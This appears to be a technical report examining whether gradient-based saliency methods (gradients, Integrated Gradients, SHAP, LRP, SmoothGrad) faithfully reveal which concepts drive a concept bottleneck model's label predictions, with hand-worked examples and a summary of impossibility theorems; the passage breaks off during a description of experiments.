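# Can gradient-based saliency maps show which concepts drive a concept bottleneck model's predictions?

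## Concept bottleneck models, saliency maps and what a faithful pathway means

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two steps. It first takes an input such as a photograph and predicts scores for a list of named properties, called *concepts*, and then it predicts a label from those scores. Given a photograph of an American goldfinch, it might produce high scores for "yellow belly" and "black wing" and a low score for "hooked bill", then predict the species from those scores. A person can understand the concept scores, which is rarely possible with the hidden layers of an ordinary image classifier, and can ask which of them the species prediction depended on.

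A common tool for answering this question is the *saliency map*, which scores each concept by how strongly the label output responds to it. High scores on sensible concepts look like evidence that the model classifies birds roughly as a birder would. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model obtained its concept values, which formula produced the scores, and what someone means by calling the path from concepts to label "faithful".

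### The model and how to train it

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea and gave it its current name. A function g, the *concept encoder*, turns an input x into k concept values, ĉ = g(x). A function f, the *label predictor*, turns those values into a label, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Converting an existing network requires only resizing one layer to k units and adding a loss that trains each unit to match one annotated concept. In the basic model each concept is a single number, but the more general definition in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) allows a concept to be a vector.

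Each training example pairs an input with its true concepts and true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these data, and the difference that matters for reading a saliency map is what f is trained on.

In *independent* training, g is trained to predict the annotated concepts, and f is trained separately to predict the label from the true concepts. When the model is used, f receives g's imperfect predictions instead, and *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) links this mismatch to the regime's weaker accuracy. *Sequential* training removes the mismatch by training g first and then training f on g's predicted concepts. *Joint* training fits both functions at once, on the label loss plus λ times the loss on each concept. The label loss then also updates g, so the concept values can change in any way that improves label prediction,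 as long as the concept loss does not rise too much. The model becomes an ordinary network without concepts as λ goes to zero, and approaches the sequential model as λ grows without limit.

When the concepts are yes-or-no properties, an independent label predictor learns from zeros and ones, but the sequential and joint label predictors of Koh and colleagues learn from *logits*, the unbounded scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities.

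### Two datasets: birds and knees

Much of the evidence on these models comes from two image datasets. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers without birding expertise labelled each photograph for 312 attributes, and their labels are noisy. For example, one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote.

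The resulting concept labels are *class-level*, meaning that every photograph of a species has the same labels regardless of what it shows. A female with duller plumage than the male gets the majority's labels, as does a bird whose wing is out of sight. Because the species determines all 112 concept labels in the training data, an encoder can predict every concept correctly by recognising the species from any cue, including the background. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the encoder detects wings and bellies.

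The other collection, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), has 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's measure of arthritis severity, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels. The concepts are ten clinical readings of features such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, each at a particular site in the knee. Koh and colleagues excluded eight other readings that were absent from at least 95% of the training images. Two knees with the same grade can have different readings, so the grade does not determine the concepts as a species does.

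The label predictors differ too. For CUB, f is a single linear layer, so its gradient with respect to a concept is one weight, the same for every photograph. For OAI, f is a small three-layer network, so the gradient can change from one knee to the next.

| Training | f learns from | CUB: species wrong | CUB: concepts wrong | OAI: error in grade (0–3 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
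| Sequential | predicted concepts | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | values shaped by the label loss | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

Koh and colleagues report these results, giving the grade error as a root mean square. On CUB, joint training closes most of the gap to the ordinary network without reducing concept accuracy. The concept values became more useful for naming the species in some way that concept accuracy, the usual check on the concepts, does not measure.

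### Five ways to score a concept

Write f for the model's output score for one label, say "American goldfinch", and ĉᵢ for the value of concept i.

The plain *gradient* is the derivative ∂f/∂ĉᵢ, the rate at which the label score changes when concept i changes slightly and the other concepts stay fixed.

*Gradient × input* multiplies that derivative by the concept's value, giving ĉᵢ · ∂f/∂ĉᵢ. In a linear model, this product is exactly the term that concept i adds to the score. But the product is always zero when the input is zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an image of a black ball, which can never be highlighted on the map if black has the pixel value zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Similarly, a concept coded as zero because the bird lacks it gets no attribution, even when its absence identifies the species.

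*Integrated Gradients* (IG), from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference point c′ to the actual concept values, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (ĉᵢ − c′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(c′ + α(ĉ − c′))/∂ĉᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(ĉ) − f(c′), a property called *completeness*. The motivating example for IG is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. IG, starting from 0, gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole change in output.

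*SmoothGrad* adds random noise to n copies of the input and averages their gradients: (1/n) Σ ∂f(ĉ + noise)/∂ĉᵢ. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it because an image classifier's gradients can differ sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person.

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (LRP) starts from the output score and works backwards through the network, splitting each unit's share among the units that feed it while keeping the total constant. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it as a set of constraints that several splitting rules can satisfy. The usual rule splits in proportion to what each unit contributed. Adding a small constant to the denominator for stability gives ε-LRP. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable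 AI*, state that ε-LRP equals gradient × input up to a scaling factor if that constant is ignored. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, limit this equivalence to networks that use ReLU activations, have no bias terms and apply the same rule in every layer.

The reference point c′ in IG is the *baseline*, which represents the absence of whatever the map is meant to explain. The choice of baseline can completely change the scores. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives each input a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both results are valid because each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

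The meaning of an all-zero baseline in a concept bottleneck model depends on how the concepts are encoded. If the label predictor learned from zeros and ones, zero means that the concept is absent. If it reads logits, zero means a probability of one half, so the baseline represents a bird for which every concept is as likely to be present as absent. The OAI readings are standardised, so zero is the average of each reading across the knees in the training set.

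### From label to concepts, or from concept to pixels

We can draw a saliency map for either of the model's two parts, and Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew both in their paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* Applied to f, a saliency method scores the concepts behind a label, so we can see whether "black wing" counts towards "American goldfinch". Applied to g, it scores the pixels behind a concept, so we can see whether "black wing" responds to the wing.

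Both kinds of saliency map remain in use. *SketchXplain* (2026), a system that explains image classifiers through sketches, uses the gradients of the label with respect to the concepts as importance weights. It keeps these weights separate from the concept predictions because a concept can be clearly present without affecting the label. It also draws a pixel map for each concept. *SL-CBM* (2026) trains a model so that its pixel maps for concepts and classes fall on the relevant parts of the image. This report concerns the map from label to concepts. A pixel map can show that "black wing" responds to the whole bird, but not what f does with the concept's value afterwards.

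### Three questions in one word

Papers on concept bottleneck models use "faithful" for different properties. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) calls a concept encoder faithful if its outputs match the true concepts as closely as possible. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if keeping only its top-ranked concepts preserves the prediction and removing them damages it. *SL-CBM* uses the term "locality faithfulness", which concerns regions of the image. According to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), most designs do not guarantee faithful explanations because the model may detect concepts wrongly or the concept values may carry unintended predictive information.

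A person who asks whether the pathway from concepts to label is faithful may be asking whether the saliency map describes the label predictor correctly, whether the concept values mean what their names suggest, or whether the label depends on anything besides the named concepts. A model can do well on one of these and fail the others.

Whether the map describes the label predictor correctly is a question about f alone. For a linear f, the gradient is the weight, so there is little to dispute. For a more complicated f, judging correctness requires a standard, and Wang and colleagues point out that an input's importance has no rigorous mathematical definition. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method builds in assumptions, so a score is right or wrong only relative to a stated baseline, path or splitting rule. A correct map also describes the model, not the birds or knees in the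 data. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis well without causing it. If the label predictor relies on swelling, a correct map should still give it a high score.

Whether the concept values mean what their names say depends on g. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a *post-hoc* concept bottleneck model, which adds concepts to an already trained network, can classify competitively even when its concept values are meaningless. They replace the learned concepts with random mixtures of the network's internal activations. They also prove why this can work in a simple case. If the activations lie in a linear space of m dimensions and the model has at least m random "concepts", a label predictor can undo the mixing, recover the original activations and reproduce the original network's predictions exactly. A saliency map of such a label predictor could rank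 the values that moved the label without error, but the concept names attached to those values would be wrong.

Some models also have a *side path*, an extra route from the input to the label predictor, usually because the concept list is too short to support good accuracy. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an extreme case in which a linear label predictor receives the concepts plus one additional neuron that already encodes the label. The linear layer is easy to read, and it shows that the prediction uses no concepts. In their reverse case, the extra neuron is a dummy and the label predictor is an opaque neural network, so the label depends only on the concepts, but nobody can follow how. They measure dependence on the side path without a saliency map, by replacing its signal with one that does not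 vary with the input and counting how often the predicted label stays the same.

A side path is visible in the architecture, and a map that scores every input of f, including the extra neuron, would reveal the case Debot and Marra describe. *Leakage*, meaning extra information inside the concept values, is harder to detect. For example, the value for "black wing" might be slightly higher for goldfinches than for other black-winged birds, and f could use the difference. The map would credit the effect to "black wing" because the information reaches f through that input. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless, and even necessary when the concept list is incomplete, but even then the label depends on more information than the concept names convey.

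A map of the label predictor directly addresses only the first of these matters, the description of f, because every formula above depends only on f and the vector of concept values (plus a baseline, for some). If we replaced the encoder with another that produces the same vector for this photograph, the map would be identical, whether the new encoder used the wings, the background or random mixtures of activations. The map can therefore bear on meaning or hidden dependence only indirectly, through f. This is possible with sequential and joint training, because f learns its weights from the values that g supplies, and any extra information g encodes in those values may leave a trace in the weights.

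## What a gradient measures at the concept-to-label step, calculated by hand

Suppose a label predictor for birds reads three concepts, each coded from 0 (absent) to 1 (present): a for "yellow belly", b for "black wing" and c for "hooked bill". Its output score, or logit, for "American goldfinch" is

logit = 2a + b − 3c.

For one photograph the concept encoder gives a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, so the logit is 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.7. We know the whole function, so we can check exactly what each kind of saliency map measures.

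### One photograph, several rankings

The gradient is (2, 1, −3) for every photograph. The entry for "hooked bill" is the largest in absolute value. Raising c by 0.01 lowers the logit by 0.03, a larger change than raising a or b by the same amount would cause.

Gradient × input is (1.8, 0.2, −0.3). These scores sum to the logit, and "yellow belly" has the highest. "Hooked bill" has a small score despite its large weight because the encoder's output for that concept is close to zero.

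The gradient × input ranking changes if we measure contributions from a baseline of 0.5 for every concept, which represents a bird the encoder is undecided about. Multiplying each weight by the concept's distance from 0.5 gives (0.8, −0.3, 1.2). The absence of a hooked bill is now the main reason for predicting a goldfinch, and "black wing" counts slightly against it because 0.2 is less than 0.5. These scores also sum to 1.7, since the logit at the baseline happens to be zero. The two maps divide the same total differently, so we cannot use completeness to choose between the baselines.

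A user of a concept bottleneck model can also set a concept by hand. Setting c to 1 for "hooked bill" lowers the logit by 2.7, to −1.0. No other single concept, set to 0 or 1, would change the logit more. Someone who took the gradient × input value of −0.3 to mean that "hooked bill" hardly matters would not have expected such a large change.

| Quantity | a (yellow belly) | b (black wing) | c (hooked bill) | Largest |
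|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | −3 | c |
| Gradient × input | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | a |
| Gradient × (input − 0.5) | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.2 | c |
| Change in logit if set to 0 | −1.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 | a |
| Change in logit if set to 1 | +0.2 | +0.8 | −2.7 | c |

Every number in the table is exact, and each row measures something different about the same prediction. For a linear predictor, gradient × input also gives the change in the output from deleting a concept, with the sign reversed, but not the change from adding one.

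In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient shows that the next dollar should go into x₂. But if the person has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, then x₁ contributes $105,000 to the final capital and x₂ only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a *local* attribution and the products *global* ones, meaning that the products measure an effect relative to a baseline. They argue that explanations usually call for the products. That is reasonable for explaining why a photograph received its score, but the row for setting a concept to 1 is more useful for deciding which concept a user should double-check, and products measured from zero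 don't include it.

### Why the methods coincide on a linear predictor

A linear label predictor has the form f(ĉ) = Σ wᵢĉᵢ + β, where β is a constant called the *bias*. Its derivative with respect to concept i is wᵢ everywhere. SmoothGrad averages gradients at noisy copies of the input, so it also returns wᵢ. Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a path from a baseline c′ to the input ĉ, then multiplies it by ĉᵢ − c′ᵢ, which gives wᵢ(ĉᵢ − c′ᵢ).

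SHAP, another common method, reaches the same formula without using gradients. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the version with a single baseline Baseline Shapley. In this version, all concepts start at their baseline values and switch to their actual values one at a time. The score of concept i is the change in output when i switches, averaged over every possible order. In a linear predictor, the order makes no difference. Switching "hooked bill" from its baseline of 0.5 to 0.1 adds 1.2 to the goldfinch logit whether it switches first or last, so its SHAP score is 1.2.

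Lundberg and Lee's own definition uses the data instead of a single baseline. It treats concepts that have not yet switched as unknown and averages the model's output over the examples that match the concepts already switched. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proves that, if the concepts are statistically independent, a linear predictor's score for concept i is wᵢ times the difference between ĉᵢ and the concept's average value. This equals the IG score with the average concept values as the baseline. The values of the other concepts do not affect the score, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) also shows for linear models with several outputs.

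Concepts are rarely independent, and in CUB the species fixes all 112 concept labels. Because of this dependence, a concept can get credit even if the label predictor doesn't use it. Suppose "yellow belly" (a) and "yellow breast" (d) always occur together, in half of all photographs, and the label predictor's output is 2a. The average output is 1, and the output for a bird with both concepts is 2. Learning that either concept is present raises the expected output from 1 to 2, and then learning about the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders of learning about them gives each concept a score of 0.5, although d has no weight in the label predictor. The formula for independent concepts would give scores of 1 for a and 0 for d.

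Researchers disagree about which version is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer to replace each concept independently of the others, because averaging over matching examples confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that independent replacement evaluates the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a yellow belly without a yellow breast. The version that gives d zero is the right one for finding which concepts the label predictor uses, because changing d cannot alter the output.

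Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) also reduces to weight times value on a single linear layer without a bias. LRP-0, the version with no stabilising constant, multiplies the output Σ wⱼĉⱼ by concept i's fraction of it, wᵢĉᵢ / Σ wⱼĉⱼ, which leaves wᵢĉᵢ. With a bias, the scores depend on which version of the rule is used. Suppose we add −2 to the goldfinch logit, so that it falls from 1.7 to −0.3. The rule that Ancona and colleagues analyse assigns the bias its own share, so the concepts keep their scores of 1.8, 0.2 and −0.3. The rule as Sarpong and Commey write it divides the −0.3 among the concepts alone, in proportion to their contributions. The scores become about −0.32, −0.04 and +0.05, so every sign flips and "yellow belly" appears to be evidence against a goldfinch.

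Because of these equalities, agreement between saliency methods is not evidence that a map of a linear label predictor is informative. Koh and colleagues used a linear label predictor for CUB, so anyone who compares IG, SHAP and gradient × (input − baseline) on it, with the same baseline, is repeating the same calculation. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from features inside a language model. The three methods were identical on a linear classifier, so Xie and Al-Moubayed added a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 units, where their results could differ. On that classifier, the methods' rankings correlated at between 0.42 and 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

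Ancona and colleagues prove a related result for gradient × input, IG, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and the deletion of one input at a time. If the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, all five methods give scores that sum, for any group of inputs, to the change in output from setting that whole group to zero. Otherwise, none of the methods can achieve this for every group.

### Changing the code for "present" and "absent"

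Coding an absent concept as 0 and a present one as 1 is a convention. A programmer could instead use −1 and 0, or −1 and 1, and adjust the label predictor to keep every prediction the same. The goldfinch predictor then gives the following maps, with a logit of 1.7 in every row.

| Absent / present | Concept values | Gradient | Gradient × input | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 2, 1, −3 | 1.8, 0.2, −0.3 | absent |
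| −1 / 0 | −0.1, −0.8, −0.9 | 2, 1, −3 | −0.2, −0.8, 2.7 | present |
| −1 / 1 | 0.8, −0.6, −0.8 | 1, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.8, −0.3, 1.2 | halfway |

"Yellow belly" goes from the strongest evidence for a goldfinch to weak evidence against it because the concepts were recoded. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient × input has an implicit baseline of all zeros. Recoding changes what zero means, so the same formula compares the photograph with a different bird.

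Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated the effect on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained it on pixels coded from 0 to 1, then made a second network for pixels coded from −1 to 0 by changing only the first layer's biases. Both networks made the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy, and had identical gradients. But gradient × input, LRP and IG with a baseline of zero produced different maps for the two networks. IG produced the same map for both when the baseline was a black image (0 in the first coding, −1 in the second), because the baseline then shifted with the data. The black baseline did not fix the problem when the shift varied from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues could calculate a shift that made the outline of a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

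They concluded that a reliable method should give the same map before and after such a shift. The experiment is a strong reason to state the baseline explicitly, but a weaker reason to reject IG itself. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) describe *affine scale invariance*, which means that shifting or rescaling an input, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change IG if the baseline is converted too. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists the same property for single-baseline SHAP. If "absent" remains the baseline under all three codings, the scores remain (1.8, 0.2, −0.3).

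Plain gradients have the opposite weakness. Shifting a concept's values doesn't change its gradient, but rescaling concepts by different amounts can change their ranking. The knee readings in OAI are standardised, so a gradient there is a change in output per standard deviation. Suppose we standardised the bird concepts too, and "yellow belly" had a standard deviation of 0.5 and "hooked bill" one of 0.1. Their gradients would change from 2 and −3 to 1 and −0.3, so "yellow belly" would now have the larger gradient in absolute value, although the model's output for every bird would stay the same.

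Converting probabilities to logits is nonlinear, so affine scale invariance does not cover it. Suppose the label predictor has the same weights but reads concept logits, as in the sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues. Its gradient with respect to those logits is (2, 1, −3). Dividing each weight by p(1 − p) gives the gradient with respect to the concept's probability p, which is about (22, 6, −33) at probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. If the encoder were 99% sure of a black wing, the entry for b would be about 101 and would rank first. Its weight would still be 1, but near certainty a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in the logit.

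### The score for one class is not the prediction

A classifier with many labels computes one logit zₖ for each class k and converts them to probabilities with the *softmax* function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that this amount can be any function of the input, and that its gradient then appears in the saliency map of every class logit, even though the function does not affect any prediction.

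We can add a second class, "American crow", with the logit −a + 2b + c. For our photograph this logit is −0.4, and the probability of a goldfinch is 0.89. If we then add (0, 5, 0) to the weights of both classes, each logit rises by 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the probability stays the same for this photograph and every other. But the gradient of the goldfinch logit changes from (2, 1, −3) to (2, 6, −3), which makes "black wing" the top concept. Gradient × input becomes (1.8, 1.2, −0.3), which moves "black wing" from last place to second. Adding 10 instead of 5 would also put it first by gradient × input.

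Anyone with access to the weights could use this freedom to hide what drives a model's predictions. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered an image classifier in this way so that maps of its logits highlighted the upper left corner of every image. Maps of its probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas also show that the added term does not affect the training loss, so further training would not remove it.

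An accidental term this large is less likely in a linear label predictor. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to a concept's weights sum to zero across all classes. The average weight therefore stays at its random initial value, which is usually close to zero with 200 species.

A map of a single logit can mislead even without an added term. In the original weights, "black wing" has a weight of +1 for goldfinch and +2 for crow, so raising b makes a crow more likely and a goldfinch less likely. A map of the goldfinch logit still shows "black wing" as evidence for a goldfinch, because it reflects only the +1 weight.

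We can avoid this problem by explaining a quantity that the shared term cannot affect, most simply the difference between two class logits. Goldfinch minus crow has the weights (3, −1, −4) both before and after we add (0, 5, 0) to each class, and the negative sign on "black wing" is correct. Xie and Al-Moubayed use a similar measure to test a language model's sentiment, subtracting the logit for "awful" from the logit for "wonderful". However, we have to choose which class to subtract, and the concepts that favor goldfinch over crow may not be the ones that favor it over canary. Subtracting the average logit of all 200 species avoids this choice, but most of those species are not plausible candidates for the photograph.

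The alternative is to explain the probability. Its derivative with respect to concept i is

∂pₖ/∂ĉᵢ = pₖ (wₖᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼᵢ),

where wₖᵢ is the weight of concept i for class k. This compares the weight for class k with an average in which likely classes count more. Here it gives about (0.29, −0.10, −0.39), the weights of the logit difference multiplied by 0.097. The disadvantage is that the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. At a probability of 0.999 the multiplier would be about 0.001, and the whole map would look empty although the weights were the same.

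None of this arises when the model has a single output. The logit for a yes-or-no label is already a difference between two classes, and Koh and colleagues' OAI models predict the arthritis grade as one number.

### When the response is not a straight line

The OAI label predictor is a small neural network, so the effect of one reading can depend on the others. A single ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, is enough to cause the main difficulties.

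The function f = min(1, a + b) can be computed with one ReLU as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Setting either concept to 1 is enough to give the full output of 1. At a = b = 1 the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient × input are zero for both concepts. Shrikumar and colleagues use the same kind of network to illustrate *saturation*, and they note that deleting one input at a time also gives both a score of zero, because the remaining input keeps the output at 1. IG from a baseline of zero gives each concept a score of 0.5, because the output rises along the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and stays level along the second.

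That 0.5 is easy to misread, because deleting one of the concepts costs nothing. Two other label predictors have the same IG map at the same point:

| Label predictor | Output at (1, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1) | IG from (0, 0) | Loss if one concept is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b): either is enough | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| (a + b) / 2: each adds half | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
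| max(0, a + b − 1): both are needed | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

Single-baseline SHAP also gives each concept 0.5 in every row, because completeness requires the scores to sum to 1 and symmetry requires two concepts with identical roles to have equal scores. Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per input leaves too few degrees of freedom to represent interactions, and general impossibility theorems make this limit precise.

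The gradient matches the last column of this table, but it would not in general. In the one-input example that motivated IG, the gradient is zero, yet setting the input to 0 removes the entire output.

IG and SHAP can also give different scores once the predictor is non-linear. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, give the example of min(a, b), which outputs the smaller of two inputs. With a = 0.3, b = 0.9 and a baseline of zero, a is the smaller value along the whole straight path, so IG assigns the entire output of 0.3 to a and nothing to b. SHAP switches the concepts from the baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever concept switches last produces the whole increase, so each scores 0.15. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

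For LRP, the way a programmer happened to write the network can matter too. Its equivalence to gradient × input on ReLU networks, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) also shows, depends on how the rule treats biases. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1, and IG from zero gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. If LRP assigns no relevance to the biases, it gives (1.5, −0.5) for the network with the bias in its outer unit and (2, −1) for the one with the bias in its inner unit. If it does assign relevance to the biases, it gives (3, −1) for both networks, the same as gradient × input. So a reader who does not know which rule produced the LRP maps of two multi-layer label predictors cannot tell whether a difference between the maps means that the models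 behave differently or only that they compute the same function in different ways.

The most serious failure for concept bottleneck models involves an absent concept. The function f = max(0, a + b − 1), which requires both concepts, shows this at a = 0.9 and b = 0. The sum a + b − 1 is −0.1, so the output stays at zero under small changes and both gradients are zero. Yet setting b to 1 raises the output to 0.9. If the encoder had missed a bone spur in a knee X-ray, and the label required that spur together with another sign, the spur's score on the gradient map would be zero even though correcting the error would change the prediction. Gradient × input is also zero, and so is IG from a baseline of zero, because the output never rises along its path.

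The map also changes abruptly between nearby inputs. With a still at 0.9, raising b from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the output only from 0 to 0.01, but gradient × input jumps from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.11). The new scores sum to 1.01, about a hundred times the output, because they leave out the bias of −1. Shrikumar and colleagues describe this jump as an artefact of the discontinuous gradient. IG from zero does not jump, since its scores at b = 0.11 are only about 0.009 and 0.001.

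SmoothGrad smooths the threshold, but its result depends on the noise level. At a = 0.9 and b = 0, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each concept pushes the sum above the threshold about 24% of the time, so both concepts receive an average gradient of 0.24. Halving the noise reduces this to 0.08. IG with a baseline in which both concepts are present identifies the missing concept more directly. Moving from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0) lowers the output from 1 to 0, and IG attributes −0.09 of that change to a and −0.91 to b, close to the 0.9 that setting b to 1 adds to the output.

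## Theorems on what attribution scores can and cannot reveal

Three of the label predictors in the last section had the same Integrated Gradients (IG) map, although removing a concept left the output of one unchanged and reduced the output of another to zero. Those predictors were hand-picked, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such cases exist for every attribution method with two common properties, and for almost any question about how a flexible model behaves near an example.

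### The theorem

Write Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ for the score that a method gives to input j of model f at example x. Here μ is the baseline, either a single reference point or a distribution of them. The scores of a *complete* method again add up to the change in output from the baseline, now averaged if there are several reference points:

Σⱼ Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ.

A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), input j gets the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. IG and SHAP are complete and linear. The plain gradient is not complete.

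Now suppose a user has the scores for one example and wants to decide between two claims about the model, such as "raising this concept a little raises the output" and "raising it a little lowers the output". The user follows some rule that turns the scores into a probability of choosing the second claim. The rule's *specificity* is its probability of being right when the first claim is true, and its *sensitivity* is its probability of being right when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models for which the claim holds. Someone who ignores the scores and picks the second claim 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem states that, for every complete and linear method and every rule,

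specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No rule can therefore guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

The theorem requires the input to vary continuously around the example, with some of the baseline outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also requires the class of possible models to include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the example and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

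The theorem limits what anyone can infer from IG and SHAP scores, and both methods satisfy its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### The proof, with one concept

When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each concept, the two properties together require the score of concept j to equal fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. The score therefore depends only on the values of fⱼ at the example and at the baseline, and fⱼ can take any values elsewhere without changing it.

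The four functions below show how much freedom this leaves. Each takes one concept value c, which is 0.9 for our photograph and 0 at the baseline.

| Label predictor | Score at c = 0.9 | Gradient at c = 0.9 | Change in output if c rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: c | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 |
| B: 1.25c − 2.25 · ReLU(c − 0.8) | 0.9 | −1 | −0.1 |
| C: 1.125c − 1.125 · ReLU(c − 0.8) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D: 0.9 − 0.125c + 1.125 · ReLU(c − 0.8) | 0 | 1 | +0.1 |

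A, B and C have the same score, but raising the concept raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. A and D are the same function from 0.8 upwards, yet one has a score of 0.9 and the other 0.

In their general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues take any model behaviour near the example, attach a straight line outside that neighbourhood, and adjust the line's slope until the score reaches a chosen value. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the example can therefore have the same score. A rule that uses only the scores must treat both models alike, so if it picks one of the two behaviours with probability 0.7, it is right about the model with that behaviour 70% of the time and about the other model 30% of the time.

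A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the concept raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the concept has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result. Switching to another method with the same properties is unlikely to help, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that methods obeying the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores.

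### Do trained networks behave this badly?

The theorem is about the worst case, and training might never produce a function like B or D. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure in the data or the learning algorithm could make the scores more informative in practice, so they tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tabular (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and abalone age) and three were images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10).

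They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. To find the true behaviour, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. They then used the attribution scores to judge whether increasing the feature raises the output more than decreasing it does, and whether the output is more sensitive to the feature than in 80% of comparison cases. They repeated each test with 40 score thresholds.

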